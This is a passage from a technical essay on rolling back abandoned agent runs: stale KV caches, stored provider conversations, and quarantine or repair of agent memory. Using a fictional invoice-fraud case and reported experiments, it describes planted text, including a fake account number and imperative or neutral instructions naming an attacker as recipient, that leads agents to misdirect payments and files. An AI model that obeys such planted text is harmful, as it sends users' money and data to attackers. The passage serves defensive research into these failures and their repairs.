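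The average effect is small, but it varies widely between replies. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. In 48% of the conversations with a pass-or-fail task, a single replacement turned failure into success. More than half of all replacements changed nothing. The team chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so luck may account for some of the improvements. Still, it is plausible that in an abandoned branch, too, one wrong diagnosis causes the harm and most of the surrounding text is harmless.

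### What a correction changes inside the model

A harness that leaves the abandoned branch in the context can add a correction after it. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Xiang Ding (2026) tested how well corrections work, using texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to continue the phrase "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence gave Thursday as the day of a dinner, so "Thursday" appeared equally often in both versions.

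In eight of nine open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the old value still made the model more likely to predict it, even after it had been corrected. The odds of Thursday against Monday were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control. A model can still be almost certain of Monday after such an increase. If the odds against Thursday are 10,000 to one, making Thursday ten times as likely relative to Monday only brings them to 1,000 to one. The effect matters more when other evidence in the context also favours the old value, as the email does in the Marlow example.

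Another of Xiang Ding's experiments helps explain why the old value persists. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers take "the deer" as the object of "hunted" until "ran" rules this out. The model computes its keys and values for "the deer" before it reads "ran", so they still reflect the mistaken reading. After reading such a sentence, the models were more likely to misinterpret the next, unrelated sentence in the same way. The effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which "the deer" really was the object of "hunted".

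Ding then replaced the internal state for "the deer" with the state from a version that has a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. In the two largest models tested this way, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the misreading's influence on the next sentence almost disappeared. Replacing the state for "ran into the woods" left it largely intact. The models' later predictions therefore drew on the state they had computed for "the deer" under the wrong reading.

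A correction adds text that competes with the old text but does not overwrite it. In six of the nine models, the original meeting day still influenced the answer when the experiment blocked the answer's direct access to the sentence that stated it. The influence came through the text after that sentence, including the correction itself. Ding therefore regards appending a correction as a weaker intervention than removing the original text.

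### Whether it is enough to tell the model

The rollback notice in Guo and colleagues' Planarian depends on how well such corrections work. Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that leaves an aborted branch in an agent's transcript, tells the agent that the branch was undone, and then measures what it does next. Common benchmarks do not measure this either. Ding and colleagues note in their survey of always-on agents that AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action that relied on outdated state.

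The closest evidence comes from tests in which the context contains many outdated values. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, had models read a stream of updates to 46 items and report the latest value of each. As the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell steadily, and the wrong answers were often values that later updates had replaced. Telling the models to forget the earlier values, or marking those values as outdated, helped only slightly. Larger models did better, and with few updates, all but the groups of the smallest models had perfect accuracy. An agent that has tried and cancelled dozens of fixes to the same file has a harder task than one that has cancelled a single change to one record, whose situation is close to the easy end of the test.

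Zhang and Yang tested a general instruction to ignore anything from a rejected or rolled-back branch. With the instruction, the agent sent a file to an attacker in 14 of 45 cases, down from 25 of 45, but one model, GLM-4-9B, was as vulnerable as before. In this test the branch remained only in the cache, and nothing marked it as rejected, so the model could not tell what to ignore. A notice that names the cancelled steps would probably work better.

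Pointing out an error may still not be enough to end its influence. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) put false equations into math problems that models could otherwise solve, and found that explicitly telling the models to correct the errors did not reliably work. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models rarely retract their own wrong answers, even when they have the knowledge to do so. But that study left out large reasoning models, which retract often, so its result may not apply to the models that run many agents today.

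A current reasoning model that has just read "The change to Marlow's record was rolled back" would probably not claim that the record lists 9026. It is less clear whether the model would untick "verify bank details" on its to-do list, or treat the email with suspicion. Because the notice doesn't include the supervisor's reason for aborting the run, a model could assume a technical fault caused the abort and try to repeat the change.

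Based on the completeness criterion, an experimenter could test this by giving the same payment request to three versions of the agent: one that never ran the branch, one with the branch and a notice in its context, and one with the branch but no notice. Comparing the share of payments to 9026 across many runs of each version would show how much of the contamination the notice removes. Separate trials for false claims, assumptions and planted instructions would show which of these the notice fails to counteract.

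## When the transcript is restored but the model's cache is not

If a harness leaves an abandoned branch in the context, a developer can find it there. A more thorough harness deletes the branch from the transcript, so the next prompt contains no trace of it. In some applications, the model still computes from the deleted steps because the session has kept the KV cache, which stores the keys and values computed from text the model has already read. Zhang and Yang (August 2026) tested whether the retained cache changes what an agent does.

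### How the cache outlives the transcript

The problem arises in applications that save time by keeping the cache from the last step and sending only the new text. Codex instead resends the whole transcript. Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* describes how a developer can create a cache object and pass it to the model. In the code shown in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library appends the keys and values of new tokens to whatever that object already holds. The library has no access to the application's transcript, so it cannot detect that the cache and transcript no longer match.

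Suppose the transcript before the branch fills positions 1 to c of the cache, and the branch fills positions c + 1 to b. The application then aborts, deletes the branch from its list of messages and sends the user's next request. The tokens of that request go into the cache from position b + 1 onwards. For a token at position t in the request, the attention formula now has three parts:

oₜ = Σ(i ≤ c) aᵢvᵢ + Σ(c < i ≤ b) aᵢvᵢ + Σ(b < i ≤ t) aᵢvᵢ

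A complete rollback would remove the middle sum. With the old cache, the sum remains, and its weights can be large if the deleted text is related to the new request.

The firm in the Marlow example might run an open model on its own server and keep the cache between steps. After the supervisor aborts the run, the harness deletes the whole run from the transcript, including the email. A user then asks the agent to pay the invoice. The account ending in 9026 appears in neither the transcript nor the request, but the email's keys and values are still in the cache, so the agent may pay that account. If it does, an investigator will find no reason for the payment in the log. Replaying the logged conversation would not reveal one either, because the model would compute a new cache without the email and would probably pay the account ending in 4471.

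Spectre, a family of processor vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018, arises in a similar way. A processor executes instructions on a guess and cancels their results if the guess was wrong, but traces of the cancelled work remain in its data cache. An attacker has to measure those traces to extract a secret, whereas a language model uses a leftover KV cache directly as input to its next decision.

### How the experiment separates the cache from the text

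The agent in Zhang and Yang's experiment has to deliver a confidential summary of revenue and customer data. The finance desk is the only approved recipient, but the agent's messaging tool can reach anyone. During a branch that the application later rejects, the agent reads a text that names a different recipient, controlled by an attacker. The attacker only has to place the text where the agent will read it, and does not have to cause the rollback or know about it.

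The text reaches the agent as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message, and its wording has one of three strengths. The neutral version only states who the recipient is, the suggestive version recommends using that recipient from now on, and the imperative version demands it. Seven open-weight models, three delivery methods and three strengths give 63 combinations, which the paper calls cells.

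If the final request contained any of the attacker's text, a wrong delivery could be the result of ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. The team therefore ran each cell in four versions.

| Version | In the cache before the decision | Sent to the model at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Instructions, task and rejected text | The request to choose a recipient and deliver |
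| Rebuilt cache | Instructions and task | The same request, token for token |
| Cold start | Nothing | Instructions, task and request |
| Text left in | Nothing | Instructions, task, rejected text and request |

The stale and rebuilt versions differ only in what the model read before the request. To ensure this, the software tokenized each conversation with and without the final request and sent only the tokens after the point where the two token sequences diverged. It then checked that these tokens were identical in the stale and rebuilt versions and did not contain the attacker's name. Both conditions held in all 63 cells.

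As a control, the team repeated every cell with a rejected text that named the finance desk, to check whether a leftover branch disrupts deliveries even when it contains nothing harmful. In all versions, the team measured the outcome by the recipient the messaging tool recorded, not by what the model wrote about its choice.

### One cell, step by step

GLM-4-9B is an open model with nine billion parameters. In one of its cells, the attacker's text arrives in imperative form as a tool result. The model first reads its instructions and the task, and their keys and values go into the cache. It then explores, and a directory lookup returns the attacker's address as the required recipient. The keys and values of this result also go into the cache.

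The application now rejects the branch and deletes the lookup from its transcript, but leaves the cache unchanged. It then asks the model to choose a recipient and deliver the file, without naming anyone, and the model chooses the attacker. When the team made the same request with a cache rebuilt from only the instructions and the task, the model chose the finance desk.

### What the models did

With the stale cache, the agent delivered the file to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cells. It never did so with a rebuilt cache or after a cold start, and all 63 control cells ended with the approved recipient. Results varied widely between models. The table also includes a second run in which the instructions warned the model to ignore rejected content.

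| Model | Parameters | Stale cache, wrong deliveries of 9 | Stale cache with a warning | Rebuilt cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 billion | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 8 billion | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
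| All seven | | 25 | 14 | 0 |

In every cell, the stale cache led to the same outcome as leaving the attacker's text in the prompt. This is expected, since the cache stands in for the text. The figure of 25 therefore measures how easily these seven models accept a wrong recipient from something they have read. The stale cache matters because the text still affects the model after the application has deleted it.

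A developer can therefore estimate a newer model's exposure from ordinary prompt injection tests. But a model that resists the text still has it in its cache, so the rollback does not meet Zhang and Yang's requirement for the model's state even when the agent behaves correctly.

The wording of the text made a fairly small difference. The neutral version succeeded in 7 of 21 cells, the suggestive version in 8 and the imperative version in 10. All three worked on Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B, so the differences come entirely from Granite and Qwen2.5. A filter that searches for commands would miss the neutral version, which reads like an ordinary fact. The text succeeded in 10 of 21 cells when it was delivered in tool results, 8 in user messages and 7 in retrieved documents.

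A stale cache is also longer than a rebuilt one, which moves the final request to later positions. To test whether this alone could confuse the model, the team replaced the attacker's name in the rejected text with the same number of neutral tokens and left the rest unchanged. Deliveries to the attacker fell from 25 to 0. This rules out length as the cause, although the model was very unlikely to deliver to a name that no longer appeared anywhere. The controls that named the finance desk are at least as informative, because they show that a leftover branch alone didn't lead the agent to a wrong recipient.

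Zhang and Yang then tried five kinds of action on the four models that had made at least one wrong delivery. The stale cache changed the action in 128 of 180 cells, with 36 cells for each kind: 28 messages, 28 payments, 27 emails, 22 file deletions and 23 uploads of login credentials. Qwen2.5-14B, which had failed only once in the main test, failed in 11 of its 45 cells, including 4 of 9 file deletions, so a low failure rate on one task is weak evidence that a model is safe on another. DeepSeek's model again made no mistakes.

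### Rollback features that stop at the transcript

Few applications control the cache directly, as the team did in the main test, so they also built a small application that opens a session, explores, aborts and then decides. Its faulty abort deletes the branch from the transcript but keeps the cache. With this abort, the application produced the same 25 wrong deliveries as the main test, with the same number for each model. With an abort that also rebuilt the cache, it produced none.

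Ordinary code can cause the fault. With three of the models, the team used only the standard way to continue a conversation in Hugging Face's library, and rejected a branch by removing it from the list of messages. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B again failed in all nine cells, and DeepSeek's model in none.

The team also tested a proper rollback feature, time travel in the agent framework LangGraph, which lets a developer return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. They paused the agent before its decision, used time travel to drop the branch, and then inspected LangGraph's saved state. In all 45 cells, the attacker's name was in the checkpoint before the abort and missing from the one after it. The agent still delivered the file to the attacker in 25 of the 45. The test covered five of the seven models, and each failed as often as it had in the main test.

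LangGraph restored the state it stores, as documented, but its documentation does not cover caches kept elsewhere. Zhang and Yang supplied that cache themselves, so the result does not apply to LangGraph applications that send the full list of messages to the model at every step. It does show that a rollback can be incomplete even when both components work correctly. When the team added a cache rebuild to the same abort procedure, the wrong deliveries stopped.

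### Three ways to repair the cache

The most direct repair is to rebuild the cache. The server discards what it stored for the session, and the model processes the restored transcript from the beginning.

The server can also truncate the cache by deleting everything after position c. Because a later token never changes the keys and values of an earlier one, the remaining entries are the same as if the branch had never run. This works only if the branch is at the end. If the application removes a cancelled step but keeps the text that followed it, the model has already computed that text's keys and values with the cancelled step in its context. Xiang Ding's experiments with corrected meeting days showed that an old value can continue to have an influence through such later text.

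Truncation could also fail for models that limit how far back some layers can attend. Hugging Face's library gives such layers a fixed-length cache and drops old tokens as new ones arrive. Any tokens dropped to make room for the branch would still be missing after the server deleted the branch.

The third repair is to save a copy of the cache before the branch begins and restore it after an abort. This avoids the problem of missing tokens, but the server needs memory for every copy.

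All three repairs stopped every wrong delivery in the 36 cells of the four susceptible models. Zhang and Yang estimated costs only for the rebuild, which they compared with emptying the whole server's cache. They timed how long a serving engine takes to read a prompt of n tokens and fitted the formula

t(n) = 16.17 + 0.0127n milliseconds.

| Situation | Rebuild one session's cache | Empty the server's whole cache |
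|---|---|---|
| Shared server, 64 sessions | 101 ms | 6,481 ms |
| Long agent sessions, 32 on one server | 2,301 ms | 73,620 ms |
| A single session of 128,000 tokens | 1,620 ms | 1,620 ms |

The advantage in the first two rows almost exactly equals the number of sessions, because emptying the whole cache forces the server to recompute all of them. A developer would have little reason to empty the whole cache for one cancelled branch. The absolute times are less reliable, because the measurements stop at 960 tokens and the formula extends them in a straight line to prompts more than a hundred times as long. Zhang and Yang acknowledge that real reading times grow faster than that. The formula gives 1.7 seconds for the median coding prompt of about 132,000 tokens that Fan and colleagues found, so an actual rebuild would probably take longer. Truncation should be much faster because the model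 has nothing to recompute, but the paper contains no timings for it.

The warning to ignore rejected content was a poor substitute for any of these repairs. It prevented 11 wrong deliveries, seven by Phi-3.5-mini and four by Granite. It made no difference to GLM-4-9B, even though it included an instruction to deliver only to the approved recipient. The application recorded the rejection only by deleting text from its transcript, so nothing in the cache showed the model which content the warning referred to. The remaining failures followed no obvious pattern. For example, with the warning, Phi-3.5-mini ignored a tool result that demanded the wrong recipient but followed one that only suggested it.

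### Which systems are exposed

The figure of 25 in 63 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because Zhang and Yang chose the texts, the vehicles and the models, and wrote every rejected text to name a wrong recipient. The model also always picked its most probable next token, so each cell has one fixed outcome. Many applications instead choose randomly between likely tokens, but this made little difference in Phi-3.5-mini, the one model Zhang and Yang tested this way. Over 180 runs at a common setting, it sent the file to the attacker 178 times with the stale cache and never with a rebuilt one.

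The models are small and all date from 2024 or 2025. Many agents now run on much more capable models, which may be harder to mislead. In a supplementary test that left the attacker's text in the prompt, two newer models resisted it completely. But size alone does not protect a model, since Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, failed in all nine cells of the stale-cache test. No one appears to have published an independent replication.

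The most important limit concerns the software that runs the model. Zhang and Yang classified common systems by how they reuse a cache, based on public documentation.

| System | How it reuses the cache | After the application deletes a branch |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang, widely used servers for open models | They match stored entries against the tokens of each new request | The deleted branch has no effect |
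| llama.cpp, a program often used to run models on personal computers | It keeps a session's cache but uses only the part that matches the new request | The deleted branch has no effect, unless the application saves and reloads the cache itself |
| Hugging Face's library, with a cache carried from step to step | It adds new tokens to the cache it receives | The branch remains until the application repairs the cache |
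| Servers that keep one cache per session and accept only new text | They add new tokens to the session's cache | The branch remains until the server or application repairs the cache |
| Commercial services | Not visible from outside | Unknown |

The servers that handle most large-scale use of open models therefore don't have this problem by default. The risk is greatest for a firm that runs a model itself and has written its own code to keep sessions fast.

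According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the cache stores keys and values, and a request can reuse them only if its entire beginning, including instructions and tool definitions, matches that of an earlier request. A customer who sends the full restored transcript should therefore not get the deleted branch back. No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the guide's description with a test like Zhang and Yang's.

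The same design can make a rollback cheap. OpenAI notes that changing a request does not necessarily discard existing cache entries. If an application returns to the exact transcript from before the branch and the server still has an entry for it, the server can reuse that entry, which holds the correct state. The customer then pays a tenth or less of the normal input price for those tokens on recent models.

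### Conversations that the provider stores

Customers of commercial models are more likely to have a different problem, which arises when an application, unlike Codex, relies on a second copy of the conversation that the provider stores. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, an application can send only the new message and the previous response's identifier, and the server supplies the earlier conversation. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off.

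If a cancelled run produced the fourth, fifth and sixth responses in a chain, an application might delete them from its own transcript but send the next message with the identifier of the sixth. The model would then receive the entire cancelled run as text, even without a stale cache, and the application's log would look as clean as it did in Zhang and Yang's tests. To exclude the cancelled run, the application has to continue from the third response. The later three may stay in storage for weeks, but they do not affect the model as long as no request refers to them.

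The application can also use a conversation object, which is a stored history with a permanent identifier. The object includes messages, tool calls and tool outputs, works across sessions and devices, and does not expire after 30 days. If an application keeps using the same object after an abort, it may pass a cancelled step to the model months later.

Google has a similar system, the Interactions API, which stores exchanges by default for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. A new request can refer to an earlier one by its identifier. VentureBeat reports that the stored history includes tool outputs and the model's "thought" processes. Both companies let developers turn storage off and send the whole history themselves, which leaves only one transcript to roll back. This is somewhat less convenient and may be slower, since Google advertises more efficient caching for conversations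 that it stores.

The model's reasoning is harder to deal with. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these can contain conclusions that never appear in its visible messages. In the Marlow example, the model might reason that the bank details are now verified and then write only that it has updated the record. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 models do, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

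The application receives this reasoning only in opaque form, so a developer cannot search it for 9026 or for a mistaken diagnosis. But the application can remove whole reasoning items along with the cancelled steps. OpenAI advises developers who send reasoning items back to preserve the history that produced them, which is another reason to remove the items and the steps together.

Developers can also tell the service to leave out reasoning from earlier turns. This removes sound conclusions as well as false ones, and it does not affect the current turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so a branch that the agent abandons halfway through a task often belongs to the current turn, in which case its reasoning stays.

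A developer who keeps the branch and adds a rollback notice can lose the notice by putting it in the top-level or system instructions. In a chain of stored responses at OpenAI, top-level instructions apply only to the request that contains them, and Google treats system instructions the same way. The notice would disappear at the next request, while the cancelled steps it refers to would remain in the stored history.

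## Memory written during an abandoned run, and how to quarantine it

Once a firm has restored the transcript and rebuilt the cache, the model's next prompt contains nothing from the cancelled run. But the agent in the Marlow example also saved a note to persistent memory that Marlow has moved to the account ending in 9026. The harness may load that note in any later session, even one that starts with an empty transcript. Undo functions for sessions often leave such notes in place. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores one session's state but not what the agent keeps for the user or the application as a whole.

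### From a note to a summary to a later session

Many memory systems condense notes, because a model cannot read hundreds of them before every task. Suppose the firm's software writes a short overview of each supplier every night. The run that changed Marlow's record is still waiting for approval when the nightly job starts. The job combines the note from that run with older ones, and the overview now reads: "Marlow Packaging delivers on Tuesdays, allows 30 days for payment, account ending in 9026."

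The next morning the supervisor aborts the run and deletes the note. The overview does not change, because it is a separate text. A week later, in a new session, a user asks the agent to pay Marlow's invoice. The harness loads the overview, which gives the agent the account number without the email it came from, so the agent has less reason to doubt it than it did during the original run. If the nightly job builds each overview from the previous one, the number can remain in memory indefinitely.

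Ding and colleagues find this weakness in both common methods of forgetting. Some systems gradually rank old entries lower, and others let the user delete entries by hand, but copies in summaries survive either way. The survey also cites an experiment in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory. Deleting the note about Marlow but not the overview would also leave an outdated conclusion without its source.

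*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much derived material stays in use after its source becomes invalid. On two agent benchmarks, systems that did not follow up on derived entries left 69.8% to 94.3% of the invalidated memory exposed to the agent.

In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tracked a bad note across sessions of a running agent based on Qwen2.5-14B. In the first session, the agent read a reference file about travel expenses, to which an attacker had added a line telling readers to consult a restricted file for reimbursement questions. The agent saved a note with this instruction and a useful fact, that contractors can claim up to $45 a day for meals. In later sessions, it went back to the restricted file. This happened in all six runs without repair, three with this task and three with a similar one about staff training.

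### Quarantine step by step

Memory quarantine applies to an agent's notes the rule that databases use to avoid cascading aborts. A harness could implement it in four steps:

1. When a run starts, the harness gives it an identifier and attaches that identifier to every memory entry the run writes. If the run edits or deletes an existing entry, the harness saves the change beside the old version instead of overwriting it.
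2. While the run is open, it can read its own entries as well as all committed ones. Other runs and background jobs can read only committed entries.
3. If the run commits, the harness makes all its entries visible at once.
4. If the run aborts, the harness discards its entries, including any summaries and search-index records made from them.

For a run r, the readable memory is therefore

visible(r) = {m : m is committed} ∪ {m : run(m) = r},

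where run(m) is the run that wrote entry m. If both sets contain a version of the same entry, r reads its own.

Under these rules, the nightly job could not have read the note about Marlow, because the run was still open. The overview would have kept its old text, and aborting the run the next morning would have removed the only copy of the claim in memory. The harness would not have had to search for entries derived from the note, since nothing outside the run could have produced any.

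The abort would also discard the note that the supplier database rejects changes without a reason code, unless the developer exempts such lessons. Agents that work in parallel cannot use each other's discoveries until the run that made them commits, which is a disadvantage if a run lasts for days.

Committing a run doesn't require trusting everything in it. *MemTX* (2026) states that "a memory write is not a belief commit." Its memory entries pass through several stages, and the agent can base an irreversible action only on entries that have matured. Under such a rule, the agent might use the new account number in a draft reply to Marlow but not in a payment.

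Quarantine protects only the memory, not the agent's transcript. If the email is still in the transcript after the abort, the agent can write the same note again during its next task. The new note carries the identifier of a legitimate run and becomes visible when that run commits. *MemTX* leaves a similar problem open, in which transcription and retries can carry content past the commit. A harness can avoid the problem by restoring the transcript along with the memory, or by giving the run its own context from the start.

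### Where quarantine fails

Quarantine depends on someone declaring that a run has ended, but a user may close the window or move on to another request in the same conversation, or the process may crash. The harness then needs a default. Committing after a deadline publishes notes from abandoned work that nobody approved, while aborting discards the notes of a run that was only slow. Aborting seems the better choice for bank details, but an assistant whose conversations never formally end would then never remember anything. A developer could instead commit after every message, but the notes would then already be committed if the user changed their mind two messages later.

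A second weakness is that people often discover contamination after the commit. Suppose the supervisor overlooks the missing phone call and approves the run. Three weeks later, the real Marlow asks why the firm hasn't paid. By then the harness has published the note, the nightly job has rewritten the overview about twenty times, and the agent has saved hundreds of unrelated notes. Quarantine can't help at this point, because it only holds notes back until someone approves the run.

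A check like Cordon's before the commit could have helped. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that every entry have an authenticated source and pass an explicit authorisation check before it enters long-term memory.

Summaries cause a third difficulty because a single sentence can combine information from good and bad sources. The overview gives the correct delivery day and payment terms but a false account number. Deleting the sentence would remove the false number but also lose the correct details. The software has to rewrite the overview from the unaffected notes, which it can do only if it still has them.

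### How common rollback is

If the discovery comes late, the firm needs a way to repair memory that is already in use. Few systems seem to offer one. Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works by the stages of stored state they cover, using ten stages that range from observing and writing to auditing and rollback, and allowing several labels per work. They found a rollback mechanism in 27 works and retrieval in 269.

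The exact number is uncertain. A second coder independently labelled 236 of the works. At least one coder marked rollback in 19 of them, but both did in only 11. The count of 27 also combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Dealing with Marlow's note requires only the first. The team searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the share in the wider literature is probably below the 6% implied by the count.

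The share has risen from zero before 2025 to 9.5% of the works from 2026. The search ended in June 2026, before some of the newest systems appeared. The survey also found no work that reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or how much overhead it adds. That finding is slightly unfair to Zhao and colleagues, whom the survey cites, because they measured the overhead of repairs after a source was deleted or corrected.

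### Returning the whole memory to an earlier version

ChronoMem, the system that Su and colleagues built, treats memory like a document with a version history. After every write, it saves a snapshot of the entire memory and a short description of what changed. To undo something, a user can write a request in ordinary language, such as "go back to before Marlow changed its account". The software searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning, and scores each version v as

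score(v) = 1/(k + rank in the word search) + 1/(k + rank in the meaning search),

where k is a constant, commonly 60. A version near the top of both lists gets the highest score. A separate model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the winner.

Restoration is reliable because it only loads a saved snapshot, but finding the right snapshot is hard. In tests based on LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, ChronoMem ranked the right version first for 20.5% of requests and in its top five for 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, which tests how agents handle a stream of new information, its first choice was right 33.4% of the time according to the paper's results table, although the paper's text gives 39.4%. A firm should therefore have someone confirm the version before the software restores it.

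The team then asked three small models questions whose answers depended on the earlier state. With Qwen2.5-7B on LoCoMo, answers scored 38.5% after a ChronoMem rollback, 27.1% when the model received only retrieved excerpts, and 20.6% when it received the whole history and was told to answer as if the later part had not happened. The three methods ranked in the same order with the other two models. These results favour restoring the memory over instructing the model, but small models struggle to use a long history even without a rollback, so contamination may explain only part of the gap.

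A harness that aborts a run can skip the search by recording the version number when the run begins and returning directly to that version. But ChronoMem removes every version after the restored one, so if other runs have written to the same memory in the meantime, their notes are lost too. If the account number is discovered after three weeks, removing it this way also deletes three weeks of notes about all suppliers.

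An old snapshot can also contain information that somebody has since asked the firm to delete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore requires a restored memory to comply with the deletions and access rules in force when it is restored.

### Removing a suspect entry and its descendants

Uyar's method removes less. Every stored object has a list of its parents, the objects from which the agent or the software produced it. After someone identifies a suspect object, called a root, the software follows these links forward and revokes every stored entry that descends from it. It then repeats only the steps that wrote those entries, using the inputs that remain.

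In the Marlow example, the root is the email. The software revokes the note and the overview, then rewrites the overview from the older notes, which contain the delivery day and payment terms but not 9026. Notes about other suppliers stay as they are. If such a partial repeat is unsafe, for example because the bad entry affected which steps the agent took, the software returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats everything that followed except the contaminated input.

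Uyar compared several methods in eight scripted tasks, each with an attack in the first session and useful information in the second. The tests used simple fixed rules instead of a language model. The table shows the results for attacks with explicit instructions. The last two columns give the number of model calls after the discovery, for a memory of separate entries and for one that keeps a rolling summary, respectively.

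| Method | Attack still works | Useful facts retained | Calls, separate entries | Calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the root, reset all memory, or revoke without repeating | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat everything after it | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective revocation and replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The follow-up sessions need 8 calls even without a repair. For separate entries, the selective method therefore adds one call, compared with nine for the full repeat. For rolling summaries, it saves no calls because the software always classified a partial repeat as unsafe and fell back on the checkpoint. This is a drawback because contamination is hardest to remove from summaries.

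In the tests with Qwen2.5, the selective method stopped the attack and kept the useful fact in all six runs. The travel task required four revocations and two repeated writes. But these runs covered only the two clearest cases with separate entries, and Uyar reports that live runs with summaries were less stable. The software also received the correct root in advance, but a firm investigating a missing payment would have to find it.

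Zhao and colleagues' software withdraws all affected entries before any repair starts, so the agent cannot read a contaminated summary while the software is fixing the note it was based on. An entry returns only after it has passed validation and everything it depends on is valid. This reduced the exposure of invalid memory to 0%, provided the links between entries were complete. It also restored 91.1% to 94.3% of the valid entries that repairing everything would have restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

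### Retiring entries that new evidence contradicts

The methods so far need a person or a program to point at the bad entry. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, let contradictions do this. Each entry in their system has a key, such as "Marlow, bank account", and a value, such as 9026. When a new observation has the same key, the system counts it as support if the value matches and as a conflict if it does not. With s supports and f conflicts, it estimates the entry's reliability as

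q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 once at least three outcomes are available. Retired entries move to an archive that the agent does not normally read and can return if new evidence supports them.

The second rule matters because a well-supported entry is hard to remove under the first. An entry with ten supports and no conflicts would need 25 conflicts before q fell below 0.3.

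Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on sequences of 160 tasks in which the agent had to choose the right tool. In one phase of 40 tasks, the tool that had worked before was no longer the right choice, and the agent was not told. The table gives success rates in that phase and in a similar phase for user preferences, except in the last row, which shows how often a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered correctly from a text in which later facts replace earlier ones. "Append-only" memory keeps every entry in use, and "last write wins" replaces an old value with a new one.

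| Test | Append-only | No memory | Last write wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.210 | 0.950 |
| Tools working on real files | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 0.950 |
| Changed user preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | not given | 0.872 |
| Replaced facts in a text | 0.583 | not given | 0.890 | 0.890 |

An agent with outdated memory did worse than one with no memory at all in the first three tests. Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for this. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η the probability that it then follows that entry, and b the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

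ξη > b.

But a fixed program chose the actions in the first three tests, so they show what happens when an agent trusts its memory, not how often a current language model would do so. A model that reads two conflicting entries, or gets an error from the old tool, may work out what has changed.

TEPA's advantage over simpler methods is also narrower than it appears in the first two rows. In those rows, "last write wins" kept the outdated tool because it saved a new value only after a success. When the text stated each new fact directly, "last write wins" did as well as TEPA. For user preferences, a version of TEPA that tests new entries before using them did no better over the whole sequence than having no memory. In a small test with a very long text, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory scored 0.350.

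The method also depends on good keys. When a fifth of the keys were wrong, success after the change of tool fell from 0.950 to 0.777. If one note has the key "Marlow, bank account" and another has "Marlow, payment details", the system will not detect any conflict between them.

Fraud is a particularly difficult case. By default, TEPA requires three supporting observations before it proposes a new entry, so the single email from "Marlow" would not have been enough. But if an entry with the false account did become active, each completed payment could count as a success and make the entry look more reliable until the real Marlow complained.

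Retiring a false value does not restore the true one. If the agent had overwritten an older note that listed 4471, retiring the false value would leave the memory with no account for Marlow. *MoM* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a memory that keeps displaced values with their origin and status. In the paper's test, this memory recovered from all the committed errors, while a memory that overwrites old values recovered from none.

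### Lineage and delay

Selective repair depends on an accurate record of which memory entries were derived from which others. Uyar shows that the repaired memory is independent of the suspect roots if four conditions hold: all influence between sessions passes through recorded objects, the links between those objects are complete, the suspect roots include every real root, and repeating a step with the same inputs gives the same output. If a link is missing, the software leaves a contaminated entry in use and reports no error.

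A harness can record such links itself. *When Evidence Changes* (2026), which adapts Zhao and colleagues' method, uses parents recorded by the host software. The host can record which notes it put in the context before the model wrote a new one, but it can't determine which of them the model used, so there is again a choice between a strict and a narrow cascade. If the harness lists every note in the context as a parent, one bad email early in a long session could lead it to revoke everything the agent wrote afterwards. If it lists only the notes that the model cites, it may miss a summary that repeats the account number without a citation.

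Delay makes repair harder because each day gives the agent more chances to build on a false note and act on it. Neither ChronoMem nor Uyar's method reverses external effects, so if the firm has already paid two invoices to the account ending in 9026, repairing the memory can only prevent a third payment. The firm also needs records from before the mistake. If it deletes snapshots and source notes after two weeks to save space, it cannot use them to repair an error that Marlow reports after three weeks.

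## Running the trial in a separate context

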